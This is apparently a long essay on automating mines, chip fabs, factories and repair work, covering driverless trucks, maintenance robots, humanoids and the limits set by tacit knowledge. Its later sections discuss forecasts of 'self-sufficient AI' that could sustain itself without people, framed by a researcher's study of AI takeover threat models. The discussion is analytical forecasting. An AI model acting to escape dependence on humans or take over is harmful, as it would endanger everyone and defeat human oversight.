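Komatsu sold the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008, according to Mining Connection. Mining Technology, using figures from the data company GlobalData, puts the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide at 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later. China accounted for most of the increase, going from 562 to 2,090, while Australia had 1,024. GlobalData expected close to 5,000 worldwide by the end of 2030.

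That forecast already looks too low. The Chinese company EACON says it alone has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, though the trade magazine Skillings warns that nobody has independently audited EACON's figures. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* that another Chinese company, CiDi, has over 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines. The trucks also vary a lot in size. Komatsu's 1,000th very large driverless truck, which Pitts says entered service at a Nevada gold mine, carries 290 tonnes, more than three times as much as a truck at Yimin.

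Most claims about output come from companies that sell the systems. Caterpillar claims in *Cat® 794 AC mining truck* that productivity is up to 30 per cent higher than with drivers. Skillings cites a study in the journal Communications Engineering that found a 35 per cent rise at Yimin in the maximum number of trips a truck could make in a day. A mine may not produce 35 per cent more, because the excavators, crusher or blasting may become the bottleneck.

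At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, driverless trucks have hauled more than 500 million tonnes. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* reports that the first 100 million took over three years and the most recent 100 million took five months. The mine was converting more trucks to driverless operation for much of that time, so the figures don't show that each truck became more productive.

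Safety seems to have improved considerably. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. This is a before-and-after comparison at one mine, so other changes may have contributed. Even so, with no driver on board, a rollover can't injure one.

The effect on staffing is also large. Roy Hill has 78 trucks. With one driver per truck and four crews sharing the work around the clock, the mine would need 312 drivers, not counting cover for holidays. A controller at another mine said that one controller looked after about 25 trucks while a colleague built the map. At that ratio, 78 trucks would need four such pairs per shift, or 32 people across four crews. This comparison is only illustrative, and the 32 excludes the people in the pit who recover stopped trucks and check the roads.

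The controllers' work can be gruelling. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of controllers who went up to six hours without a break because nobody could replace them. Many former drivers now do this kind of job, though Evans, in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, reports that some drivers at the Boddington gold mine chose to leave instead of retraining. She quotes Sharon Parker, who studies work and technology, comparing the risk of losing skills to that of pilots forgetting how to fly. Today's controllers can often draw on years of driving, but their successors may never have driven a haul truck. This would fit Ide's model, in which automating the easier work leaves fewer people with the experience to handle the rest.

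### Crushing, grinding and separating the ore

At the crusher, people in a control room watch the flow of rock, and an operator uses a hydraulic hammer, often by remote control, to break lumps that jam the opening. Conveyors then carry the ore to grinding mills, which are rotating drums up to about 12 metres across. In many mills, steel balls and large lumps of ore smash the rest into powder.

Operators used to judge how full a mill was partly by ear. The motor's power consumption rises as the mill fills, peaks, and then falls when the load becomes too heavy to tumble properly, so the same reading can mean too little ore or too much. Steel balls clatter against the lining when the mill is underfilled, and the sound becomes duller as it fills. Microphones can detect the difference, and controllers can also use the mill's weight to estimate how full it is. Engineers have been turning operators'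 rules for grinding into software since the days of expert systems.

Many plants then separate the mineral by flotation. Chemicals make its particles stick to air bubbles, which rise and form a froth that spills over the edge of a tank. Operators watch the froth's colour, bubble size and speed, then adjust the air, chemicals and depth. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied the steel company's interpreters, has also argued from research on nickel plants that operators acquire this sort of judgement through long experience of the work.

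Cameras now measure the froth, and X-ray instruments measure the metal in the feed (*f*), the concentrate (*c*) and the waste (*t*). From these, a plant can calculate the share of the metal it recovers:

recovery = *c*(*f* − *t*) / (*f*(*c* − *t*))

If the feed is 0.6 per cent copper, the concentrate 25 per cent and the waste 0.06 per cent, the plant recovers about 90 per cent of the copper. Because recovery can be calculated from these measurements, a control program can learn from the results without anyone explaining what good froth looks like. Collins's baker has no instrument that measures whether a loaf is acceptable.

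At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, Freeport-McMoRan and the consultancy McKinsey built a model that recommended ore plant settings, which operators could accept or reject. The companies reported that the plant processed about 5 per cent more ore than in the previous quarter and recovered slightly more of the copper. If so, the operators' habits had been good but not the best available. Automatic control makes many routine adjustments in modern plants, while people choose the targets, clear blocked pipes, clean sensors and step in when the ore changes in ways the program can't handle.

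### Relining mills and repairing trucks

Ore and steel balls wear away a mill's lining, so the plant has to stop every few months to replace the worn parts, some of which weigh several tonnes. Workers knock out the bolts with powered hammers, remove the old pieces and wash out the drum. An operator then carries in each new piece with a long mechanical arm, while others line up the holes and fasten the bolts. Russell Mineral Equipment, an Australian company, has developed tools that let workers do more of this work from outside the drum. Newer arms can make some movements automatically, but a crew still does the relining.

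The pieces often jam because repeated blows have spread the steel at their edges. Crews learn how to free them, and this skill is probably partly tacit, but a robot would also have few chances to practise it. A mill with 200 pieces and two full relinings a year would offer 400 attempts annually. At that rate, one mill would take about 33 years to provide as many trials as SHIELD had with connectors. Every extra hour of relining also reduces the plant's production, so managers have little patience for a robot that is still learning.

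Repairing mobile equipment has probably changed least. In Australia, technicians and tradespeople make up roughly a quarter of the mining workforce, and many of them maintain machines. Their share will tend to rise as driving jobs disappear, since a driverless truck still needs new tyres, hoses and brakes, and has extra sensors to clean and calibrate.

Some servicing is easy to redesign for machines. Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue brings battery-electric haulage to Eliwana mine* describes plans for a robotic charger that connects to battery-powered trucks. The truck stops in the same place every time and its socket doesn't move. Sensors can also detect when a part is wearing out, and mechanics often swap a whole component and send the old one to a workshop. But someone still has to get past mud and seized bolts to reach the component, and work out what to do if the replacement doesn't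 fix the fault.

### Remote control as a test of what is missing

Remote control is a rough test of whether a machine lacks know-how or faces some other obstacle. If a skilled person can do a job through the machine's cameras and controls, its body and sensors must be adequate, and the machine lacks the person's knowledge, some of which may be tacit. If even the expert can't do the job remotely, the body or the sensors need to be improved first.

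| Job | Can a person do it remotely? | What the machine does without a person | What seems to keep people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Yes | Most of the routine drilling | Moving between areas, and faults |
| Bulldozing | Yes | Repeats a push after a person has done the first | Planning, and other vehicles nearby |
| Digging | Yes | Well in uniform soil, less well in mixed ground | Know-how, and detecting what is in the bucket |
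| Charging explosives | Partly | Charges holes in trials | Bad holes, safety rules and the cost of a mistake |
| Relining a mill | Partly | Some movements of the arm | Jammed pieces, and few chances to practise |
| Repairing a truck | Hardly at all | Very little beyond monitoring | Access, dirt and the variety of faults |

Many underground loaders drive themselves along the tunnel and dump their load automatically, but a remote operator takes over to fill the bucket. The operator has the same machine and much the same sensor readings as the software, so the operator's know-how is a plausible explanation for the handover. It may also be cheaper to have one person fill buckets for several loaders than to develop software that does it equally well.

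Tacit knowledge is much harder to assess in repair. A mechanic's diagnosis may depend on years of unrecorded experience, but a robot with that experience would be of little use to a mine if it couldn't get a spanner onto the bolt. For now the mechanic has to be at the mine, even when the person supervising the trucks is 1,500 kilometres away in Perth.

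## Machines at work in chip plants, factories and repair

Chip plants have gone further than mines in taking people out of routine production. In a modern fab, vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, which unload and process the wafers without anyone touching them. *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (Hirabara, 2026) traces this progress to the fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, which chipmakers began opening around 2000. But these plants still employ many people. When Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in 2022, it expected them to provide about 3,000 permanent jobs.

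### Who still works in a fab

Some of the remaining manual work is simply carrying things. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that people still move materials between floors and unpack products, and that workers in older fabs push wafer containers around on carts. Little of this work depends on tacit knowledge. People still do it mostly because installing a fixed transport system in an old building is expensive.

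The more skilled staff look after the machines. Technicians do preventive maintenance, which means opening a machine on a schedule to clean it, replace worn parts and recalibrate it. Engineers adjust recipes and look for the cause when a machine stops or yield falls. Other specialists install new equipment, and TSMC blamed its delay in Arizona on a shortage of experienced installers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, has said its latest model arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. A robot would get few chances to practise a job like that.

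### Lam's maintenance robot

Lam Research, which ran the etching game, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, describes it as a robot arm on a cart. Someone docks the cart at a machine due for maintenance, and an engineer or technician then operates the arm remotely. At launch, Dextro worked on two series of Lam's etching machines. It fitted parts that wear out, tightened the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber, and removed polymer buildup from the chamber's walls, a job for which people need heavy breathing equipment.

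The performance figures come from Lam, which claims that Dextro fits the wearing parts more than twice as accurately as people do, and that people tightening the bolts by hand have an error rate of up to 5 per cent. That rate could refer to single bolts or to whole jobs. If 5 per cent of single bolts are tightened wrongly and a seal has 12 of them, about 46 per cent of hand-tightened seals would have at least one bad bolt.

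Oitzman also writes that the tasks require "sub-micron precision". The arm can't achieve that by itself, because its maker, Universal Robots, rates this model as repeatable to about 30 microns. Any further precision would have to come from the docking system and the tools. The arm can carry only 5 kilograms, so it presumably can't lift the heavier parts.

A job takes up to 30 minutes, including docking, and Lam says it typically takes two to four times longer by hand. One robot can serve up to 100 chambers if each needs a visit once a month. That would take the robot at most 50 hours a month and save roughly 50 to 150 hours of lost production time. Dextro makes the work shorter and more consistent, but an engineer still operates the robot on every job.

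Dextro covered six types of machine by early 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*, and eight a quarter later, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). On the next earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Lam's chief executive said that the number of maintenance tasks the company could automate had doubled since the start of the year, but that the rollout was still in its "very early stages". Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in use around the world, so serving them all would take about 1,000 robots at 100 chambers each, assuming that every chamber was suitable for a robot.

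A technician's feel doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to automating these jobs. With the bolts it may even cause the errors, since a technician who judges tightness by hand is estimating what a sensor can measure. The robot also relies on the cart docking in a known position, which is an example of the environmental control that Autor described.

### What chipmakers think is in the way

SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, helped publish a white paper on automating preventive maintenance in March 2026. It draws on a survey of 79 people at Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and other companies. Asia Business Daily's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야* reports that respondents expected this automation to take 8.23 years on average, and that about half said ten years. The white paper describes maintenance as heavily dependent on workers' experience. Procedures differ between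 companies, and technicians keep many records by hand.

SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports that 87.3 per cent of the survey's 79 respondents, or about 69, named equipment "not designed for automation" as a major obstacle. Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that the white paper found more than 97 per cent of component logistics unsuitable for robots. A robot that could fit a new part might therefore still need a person to fetch and unwrap it.

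SEMI concludes that the remaining problem is a lack of common standards rather than a lack of technology. The association writes standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the survey measured expectations instead of testing a robot. The two problems also overlap, because if a maintenance procedure exists mainly in a technician's head, somebody has to put it into words before anyone can standardise it.

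Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* says that the company set up a permanent team in September 2026, and that maintenance will probably come first. The team is still defining robot routes, work areas and specifications for storing parts. Component locations and maintenance procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung has to standardise the procedures before it can use robots. Of the four reasons why know-how goes unwritten, the most important here seems to be that it applies to only one machine.

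Some of the missing standards concern the exchange of information. Before opening a chamber, a technician checks that the gas is off and that the pressure inside is safe. A robot needs the same facts as signals it can use. SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form (TFOF)* (2025) sets up a group to write rules for such exchanges between maintenance robots, equipment and the factory's systems. A second group is working on the safety of mobile maintenance robots.

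### Inspection rounds and older fabs

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has started by using robots for inspection. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots made more than 90,000 inspections at its Singapore plants between April and November 2026, and that 99 per cent of missions succeeded. The robots worked below the production floor, among the pumps and pipes. Each averaged roughly 200 inspections a day, or one for every ten metres it walked.

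International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* reports that GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections onto Spot robots in two weeks. That was quick, probably because staff already knew where to look and how often. But a robot that notices a leaking pump can't yet fix it. GlobalFoundries will test Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, from early 2027, and the two companies have yet to decide which jobs would suit it.

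STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to put more than 100 humanoids into its older fabs over the next few years. In its demonstration video, a robot loads a wafer carrier into a machine. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* points out that newer fabs do this with purpose-built equipment. The humanoids therefore let the company automate a task that other machines have done for years without rebuilding its older plants.

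### Adjusting recipes and finding faults

Chipmakers automated some recipe adjustment long before the current robots arrived. Etching machines drift as their parts wear, so a program measures finished wafers and updates its estimate of how fast the machine is etching:

new rate = *λ* × latest measured rate + (1 − *λ*) × old rate

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest measurement gets. Suppose a machine has to remove 100 nanometres and the program estimates that it etches 50 nanometres a minute, so the machine runs for two minutes. If it removes only 96 nanometres, the latest measured rate is 48 nanometres a minute. With *λ* at 0.3, the new estimate is 49.4, and the machine etches the next wafer for about a second and a half longer.

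Compensating for a machine's drift keeps the process on target without revealing why the machine slowed down, which is why Intel banned it when copying a process to a new plant. An engineer still has to decide whether the drift is ordinary wear or the start of a fault.

Software can narrow the search for a fault's cause. According to SEMI, one speaker at an industry event reported that using AI to classify defects had cut the time to find a root cause from days to hours and recovered 0.3 per cent of die yield. Lam sells software that analyses data from its machines to speed up troubleshooting. Its rival Tokyo Electron is working with the chip designer Nvidia on robotic maintenance and AI troubleshooting, though Herald Business' *Tokyo Electron teams up with Nvidia to accelerate agentic AI, robotics solutions* describes plans but reports no results. All these claims come from people with something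 to sell or present. A fairer test would give engineers and software the same faults and data, then count how often each found the real cause.

### Factories that run unattended

Outside the chip industry, the best-known unattended plant belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate that the factory makes 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days. AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) gives the same figures, so the two may share a source.

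FANUC had advantages that few manufacturers have. It makes the robots, motors and controllers used in its factory as well as the ones it sells, so its engineers could change either to suit the other. A FANUC executive told Machine Design that the groundwork began in the 1980s. The 30 days cover only one run, and people still have to design the products, program and maintain the machines, and arrange supplies.

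Breakdowns limit how long a plant can run alone. If its machines are equally reliable, then on average:

time between stops in the plant = time between stops of one machine / number of machines

A plant with 100 machines that each stop once every 1,000 hours has a stop every 10 hours. It can run unattended for a month only if the machines clear most of their own faults, or if it has enough spares to leave stopped machines until someone arrives.

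Most manufacturers aim for less than a fully unattended factory. AMT, an American trade association, thinks unattended processes are more realistic for them. Siemens' *lights out factory* says that unattended production is easiest when a plant makes one standard product on a fixed schedule, and that people can watch remotely and respond to alerts. In 2012, the New York Times found 128 robots and several dozen workers per shift at a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, about a tenth as many workers as at the company's plant in China.

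Companies can also waste money trying to automate unnecessary work. In 2018, Elon Musk described a Tesla robot meant to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on battery packs. It kept failing because machines, unlike human hands, are bad at picking up fluff. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them.

### Humanoids in car plants and warehouses

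Makers of humanoid robots want to leave the factory much as it is and replace the worker. Some of the most detailed data come from Figure, a Californian company whose robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture to within 5 millimetres, ready for conventional robots to weld. In November 2025, Figure reported that over 11 months its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to 30,000 cars.

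Figure said that a full cycle took 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and that more than 99 per cent of placements succeeded. With three parts per cycle, a robot could load about 128 parts an hour, but the totals work out at 72. The robots may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line. At 72 parts an hour, a 99 per cent success rate would mean about seven bad placements in a ten-hour shift. Having no human interventions during a shift was Figure's goal, not a measured rate. The robots also needed repair themselves, and their forearms failed most often.

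Agility Robotics' robot Digit carries plastic boxes to a conveyor at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Agility said in November 2025, about 17 months after the commercial deployment began, that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes, which averages about 200 a day. A person moving one box every 20 seconds would finish 200 in a little over an hour, although the warehouse may not have had more boxes for Digit to move.

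The Chinese company UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Samsung SDS (2026), an investor in Walden Robotics, says that Walden's robots are at work on production lines in Toyota's North American plants. However, a robot can be at work on a line and still need people to step in every few minutes.

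A robot working at half a person's speed could still be worth having if it were cheap and worked two shifts. But these deployments are a weak test of whether robots can acquire tacit knowledge, because new employees quickly learn to carry boxes and load fixtures, and neither job requires the robot to find out what has gone wrong.

### Why repair is harder

Repairers work without the controlled conditions of an assembly line, as in Autor's windshield example, and often don't know at first which part has failed.

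Checking everything would take too long, so mechanics have to choose an order. If a machine has a single fault, and each check shows whether one particular part is to blame, the quickest plan on average is to start with the parts that have the highest value of:

probability that the part is at fault / time needed to check it

Suppose a loose connector has a 20 per cent chance of being the cause of a fault and takes 2 minutes to check, while a circuit board has a 60 per cent chance and takes an hour. A mechanic who checks the connector first spends an average of 50 minutes on the two checks, compared with about 61 minutes for one who starts with the board.

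Experienced mechanics seem to know these probabilities roughly. A program could calculate them from repair records, provided that the records give the true cause of each fault, not just the parts replaced, and are updated as the machines change. The Xerox instructions for code E053 omitted the dicorotron, which was the real cause, and this amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

Then someone has to reach the part and remove it. A mechanic loosening a seized bolt may oil it, heat it, tap it and work it back and forth to free the thread without snapping the bolt. The torque stops rising both when the bolt comes free and when the metal starts to give way. A robot could probably learn to tell the difference, but each failed attempt might snap a bolt and require an hour of drilling to remove it.

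Planning and rehearsal don't remove such surprises. When astronauts repaired an instrument on the Hubble Space Telescope in 2009, they had special tools for removing more than 100 small screws. Mike Massimino first had to remove a handrail to reach the screws, but the head of one of its bolts had stripped. Engineers on the ground worked out how hard he would need to pull, and he broke the handrail off by hand.

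### Robots that repair things

Several kinds of machine already do repair work or something close to it.

| System | Job | Who or what chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive machining | Shapes new metal on worn turbine blades | A program, using a scan of each blade |
| Apple's Daisy | Takes iPhones apart for recycling | A program, with a sequence for each model |
| Rolls-Royce's blade-grinding robot | Smooths damaged blades inside a jet engine | A specialist, by remote control |
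| CISBOT | Seals joints inside gas mains | An operator above ground |
| LineScout | Inspects and patches high-voltage lines | An operator on the ground |

Turbine blades wear and bend differently in service, so a fixed cutting path would remove too much metal from some and too little from others. In adaptive machining, a welder or a machine first adds metal to the worn tip. A scanner then measures the blade, software fits the ideal shape to the blade's actual shape, and a cutting machine follows the resulting path. A skilled grinder would judge the same curve by eye and hand. Before the program starts, though, people have usually taken the engine apart, cleaned the blade and decided it is worth repairing.

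Apple's disassembly robot, Daisy, does not need most of the skill of taking a phone apart because the phone does not have to work again. It chills the battery with very cold air so that the glue fails, and punches out the screws instead of undoing them. A repairer could not use these shortcuts, because they have to put the phone back together. Apple says Daisy can process 200 phones an hour.

The systems that travel to the damaged equipment are mostly controlled by people. CISBOT enters a gas main through a single excavation, crawls along the pipe while gas is still flowing, drills into each joint and injects sealant. An operator controls it using its cameras. Rolls-Royce developed its grinding robot with university researchers so that someone at the airport could attach it to the engine while a specialist elsewhere did the grinding. The specialist doesn't have to fly out, and nobody has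 to put the specialist's skill into words.

By the remote-control test applied to mining machines, these robots lack their operators' judgement. It may also be that nobody has tried very hard to replace the operators. A gas company that already has to send a crew to dig the hole saves little by removing one person from the truck.

### Swapping modules instead of repairing them

Engineers can get around much of the difficulty by designing equipment so that a whole module comes out and a new one goes in. The benefit shows in the share of time that a machine is available:

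availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A machine that runs for 500 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 98 per cent of the time. If a mechanic can instead swap the faulty module in one hour, availability rises to 99.8 per cent, even though the parts are no more reliable. The diagnosis can also be less precise, because the mechanic only needs to know which module contains the fault.

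Airlines have worked this way for decades. Many of an airliner's electronic units are boxes that slide into a rack and connect at the back as they go in. A mechanic can swap one between flights and send the faulty unit to a workshop. Technicians there still have to find the fault, but they have a clean bench and test equipment, and they can work without holding up passengers.

Oil and gas companies had a stronger reason to redesign their equipment, because some of it sits on the seabed, too deep for divers to reach. They adopted standard handles, sockets and connectors that remotely operated vehicles can grip, turn and plug in. After decades of such design, people no longer have to be beside the equipment, but pilots on a ship still drive most of the vehicles, so repairs and other tasks still rely partly on human judgement.

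Data centre technicians can replace many disks and power supplies while a server is running, but a company with thousands of servers can also leave broken ones in place. Microsoft tested an extreme version of this from 2018 to 2020 by sinking a sealed container with 864 servers off Orkney, where nobody could service them. They failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people bumping into things had both helped. It has since ended the project. A fab would find this approach harder to copy because it can't afford many spare etching machines.

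Modular equipment also has drawbacks, because the owner has to keep whole modules in stock and every added connector can fail. SEMI's white paper calls for modular equipment and common robot interfaces in fabs, but these would mainly benefit new machines. If machines last 20 years and a plant replaces them at a steady rate, only 40 per cent will be ready for robots eight years after such models go on sale. Some chipmakers still run fabs from the 1990s. But redesign doesn't always have to wait for new machines. Lam had been selling the Flex family of etching machines for years before it built a robot to maintain them.

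## Estimates of when industry could run without people

Machines in mines, fabs and factories still need people to repair them, clear blockages and bring supplies. Forecasters disagree by decades about when industry could do without those people. Part of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, and much of the rest is about the cost, reliability and number of robots.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposed the demanding target of a population of AI systems that, together with the robots, mines, factories and power plants behind it, could keep making more copies of itself if every person suddenly died. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

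Just to survive, the systems would have to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would need substitutes for materials that ran short.

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and she chose this target because systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Reaching it depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI systems can do. If an AI system could run a power station but people still ran it, the system might not get robots there in time after the people died.

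Cotra doesn't see this as a flaw, because she expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Chipmakers seem less hopeful. In SEMI's survey, they expected automating preventive maintenance alone to take about eight years, though they probably weren't assuming AI as capable as Cotra does.

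In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she later described three thresholds on the way to full automation: adequacy, parity and supremacy. Each depends on what would happen to output if the people or the machines disappeared. The table uses invented figures for an industry that makes 1,000 units a week.

| Threshold | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
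| Adequacy: AI alone produces something | 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Parity: losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | 1,000 | 350 | 300 |
| Supremacy: removing the people raises output | 1,000 | 1,050 | 300 |

The last two columns needn't add up to 1,000, because people and machines make each other more productive. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, so farming hasn't reached adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can at best agree with the computer's moves.

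Cotra applies the thresholds to whole sectors, so a single factory running without people isn't enough to show adequacy. FANUC's robot factory can run for up to 30 days with nobody inside, but its output would stop once the parts ran out or enough machines broke.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI production, which covers the chips, fabs, power plants and everything else behind AI systems, would follow. She thinks that by then AI systems could learn new skills, including those of mining and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining delay would come mainly from building enough robots and putting them to work. She therefore expects progress in AI research to remove most of the tacit knowledge bottleneck, and anyone who doubts this should expect the later milestones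 to take much longer.

### Two forecasts, decades apart

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She kept to the ten-year forecast in Cotra and Lee, an interview with Asterisk magazine. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave several estimates but said the timing was hard to quantify.

| | Cotra | Lee |
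|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More than 50% | Less than 10% (implied) |
| Within 20 years | More than 50% (implied) | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10 to 20% |

Lee mainly argues that physical technology takes longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at George Mason University. The robots worked well and seemed useful, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

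He also worries about repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot would cost too much to keep running if its elbow motor wore out after a week. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair, even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person.

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Her forecast also includes the possibility that very intelligent AI systems could bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Evidence about mechanics and chip technicians is barely relevant to that possibility, so it applies to only part of her estimate.

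The two forecasts may be closer than they look. Suppose self-sufficiency by some date requires AI systems with enough know-how, robots that are good and cheap enough, and enough of both in place. The chance of meeting all three requirements is 51 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, but only 9 per cent if each has a 45 per cent chance. Neither forecaster gave such a breakdown, but it shows how moderate disagreements about each part can produce a large one about the whole.

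Lee may not disagree much about the know-how. Cotra recalls him writing on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that they wouldn't have enough bodies. He brought up tacit knowledge later in the interview, as one more factor.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee thinks that if everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well take decades to restart the fabs. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

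Those settings might be the easiest part to recover, because fabs store them as process recipes. The restarters would find it harder to replace engineers' memories of failed experiments and their ability to work out which of several hundred operations has gone wrong. Even with all its experts available, Intel sometimes needed about a year to get the same yields in a new plant as in an existing one.

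On the other hand, engineers developed these processes once without anyone to teach them. Anyone restarting them would also have finished factories and working chips as proof that the processes can work. Similar confidence helped the Glasgow physicists persist through months of bad sapphire measurements. An estimate of decades seems more plausible for the newest processes than for the simpler ones in older fabs.

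AI systems on their own would have a deadline, because they would be running on chips they couldn't yet replace. If 10 per cent of their chips failed each year, 81 per cent would still work after two years but only 12 per cent after twenty. A slow restart could therefore fail, even if the systems would have worked everything out eventually.

The thought experiment is also harsher than most real transitions, because the workers leave without warning. AI systems would probably have worked beside a fab's staff for years before they could run it alone. Lee accepts that some AI system might by then have the information the others need. Cotra has two replies about how AI systems could get that information.

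### Training on the jobs that pay

She first replies that companies would already have used reinforcement learning to train AI systems in the Taiwanese workers' know-how, because automating those jobs is profitable. This assumes that a robot can practise the job, that the training is worth its cost, and that companies do it for enough jobs to cover the whole supply chain.

The first assumption seems to hold for short, common tasks. SHIELD learned to insert connectors with a 99.8 per cent success rate, and a simulated robot learned to free jammed windows after about 15 minutes of corrections from an operator. Companies now claim similar results for a wider range of work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes a model that, according to its maker, Generalist, reaches "production-level success rates" on many physical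 skills and can improvise when something interrupts it.

*Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a list of AI milestones, includes a November 2026 trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants. A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets from bins into trays and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. It still failed about once in every 25 attempts, at a task a new employee could learn on their first morning.

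Rare jobs are a bigger problem for this reply, since a robot gets few chances to practise relining a mill or assembling one of ASML's machines. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepts that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases. But he thinks they will often have to learn by working inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. People may also be reluctant to let a system learn from its mistakes at their expense, and a fab manager has good reason to be, since a mistake could ruin a machine or a batch of wafers.

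Lee questions how much money there is in automating fab workers, because the company would save their salaries but the fab might not run much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped open new fabs would be valuable. That seems right for fabs, but Asterisk's Clara Collier points out that many suppliers further up the chain would have less incentive to automate.

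For example, suppose a job comes up once a year at each of 50 plants and takes two people 40 hours each. That is 4,000 hours of work a year. At $50 an hour the labour costs $200,000, so a company wouldn't spend $10 million on training a robot to do it unless the stoppages were also expensive.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on such jobs. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because their training was so broad. If robots follow the same pattern, nobody will have to make a business case for automating each rare repair. But her reply depends on skills carrying over from common jobs to rare ones, which robot experiments have so far barely tested outside homes and laboratories.

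### Learning by trial

Her second reply is that AI systems might become intelligent enough to work out the missing knowledge. They would read textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by experimenting. For this to work, they would have to learn from few trials, avoid wrecking the equipment and get results soon enough to use them.

In Bao and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 did better than GPT-5.5 when neither had written notes, which is some evidence that newer models can do more without help. The notes still helped GPT-6, so it hadn't worked everything out without them.

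Better reasoning would reduce the number of rounds of experiments an AI system needs, but it wouldn't make each round shorter. If a wafer takes three months to go through a fab, and the system needs the result of one round to plan the next, it can complete only eight rounds of experiments on finished chips in two years. It could run many wafers in each round, and learn faster from test wafers that go through only a few steps. But a fault caused by an early step and a late step together might not appear until the end of the process.

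In mining and repair, a trial can be quick but expensive, for example if a seized bolt snaps. This reply is therefore less convincing for jobs where the machine is valuable and the fault takes weeks to show than for jobs where failures are cheap and obvious.

### A count of the tasks

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, which funds research and charities, is more optimistic than Lee about physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he considers what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also learn to operate robots, and that a fully automated economy could then double its output roughly every year.

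In a longer companion essay, he counted the tasks that such an economy would have to automate. The method goes roughly like this:

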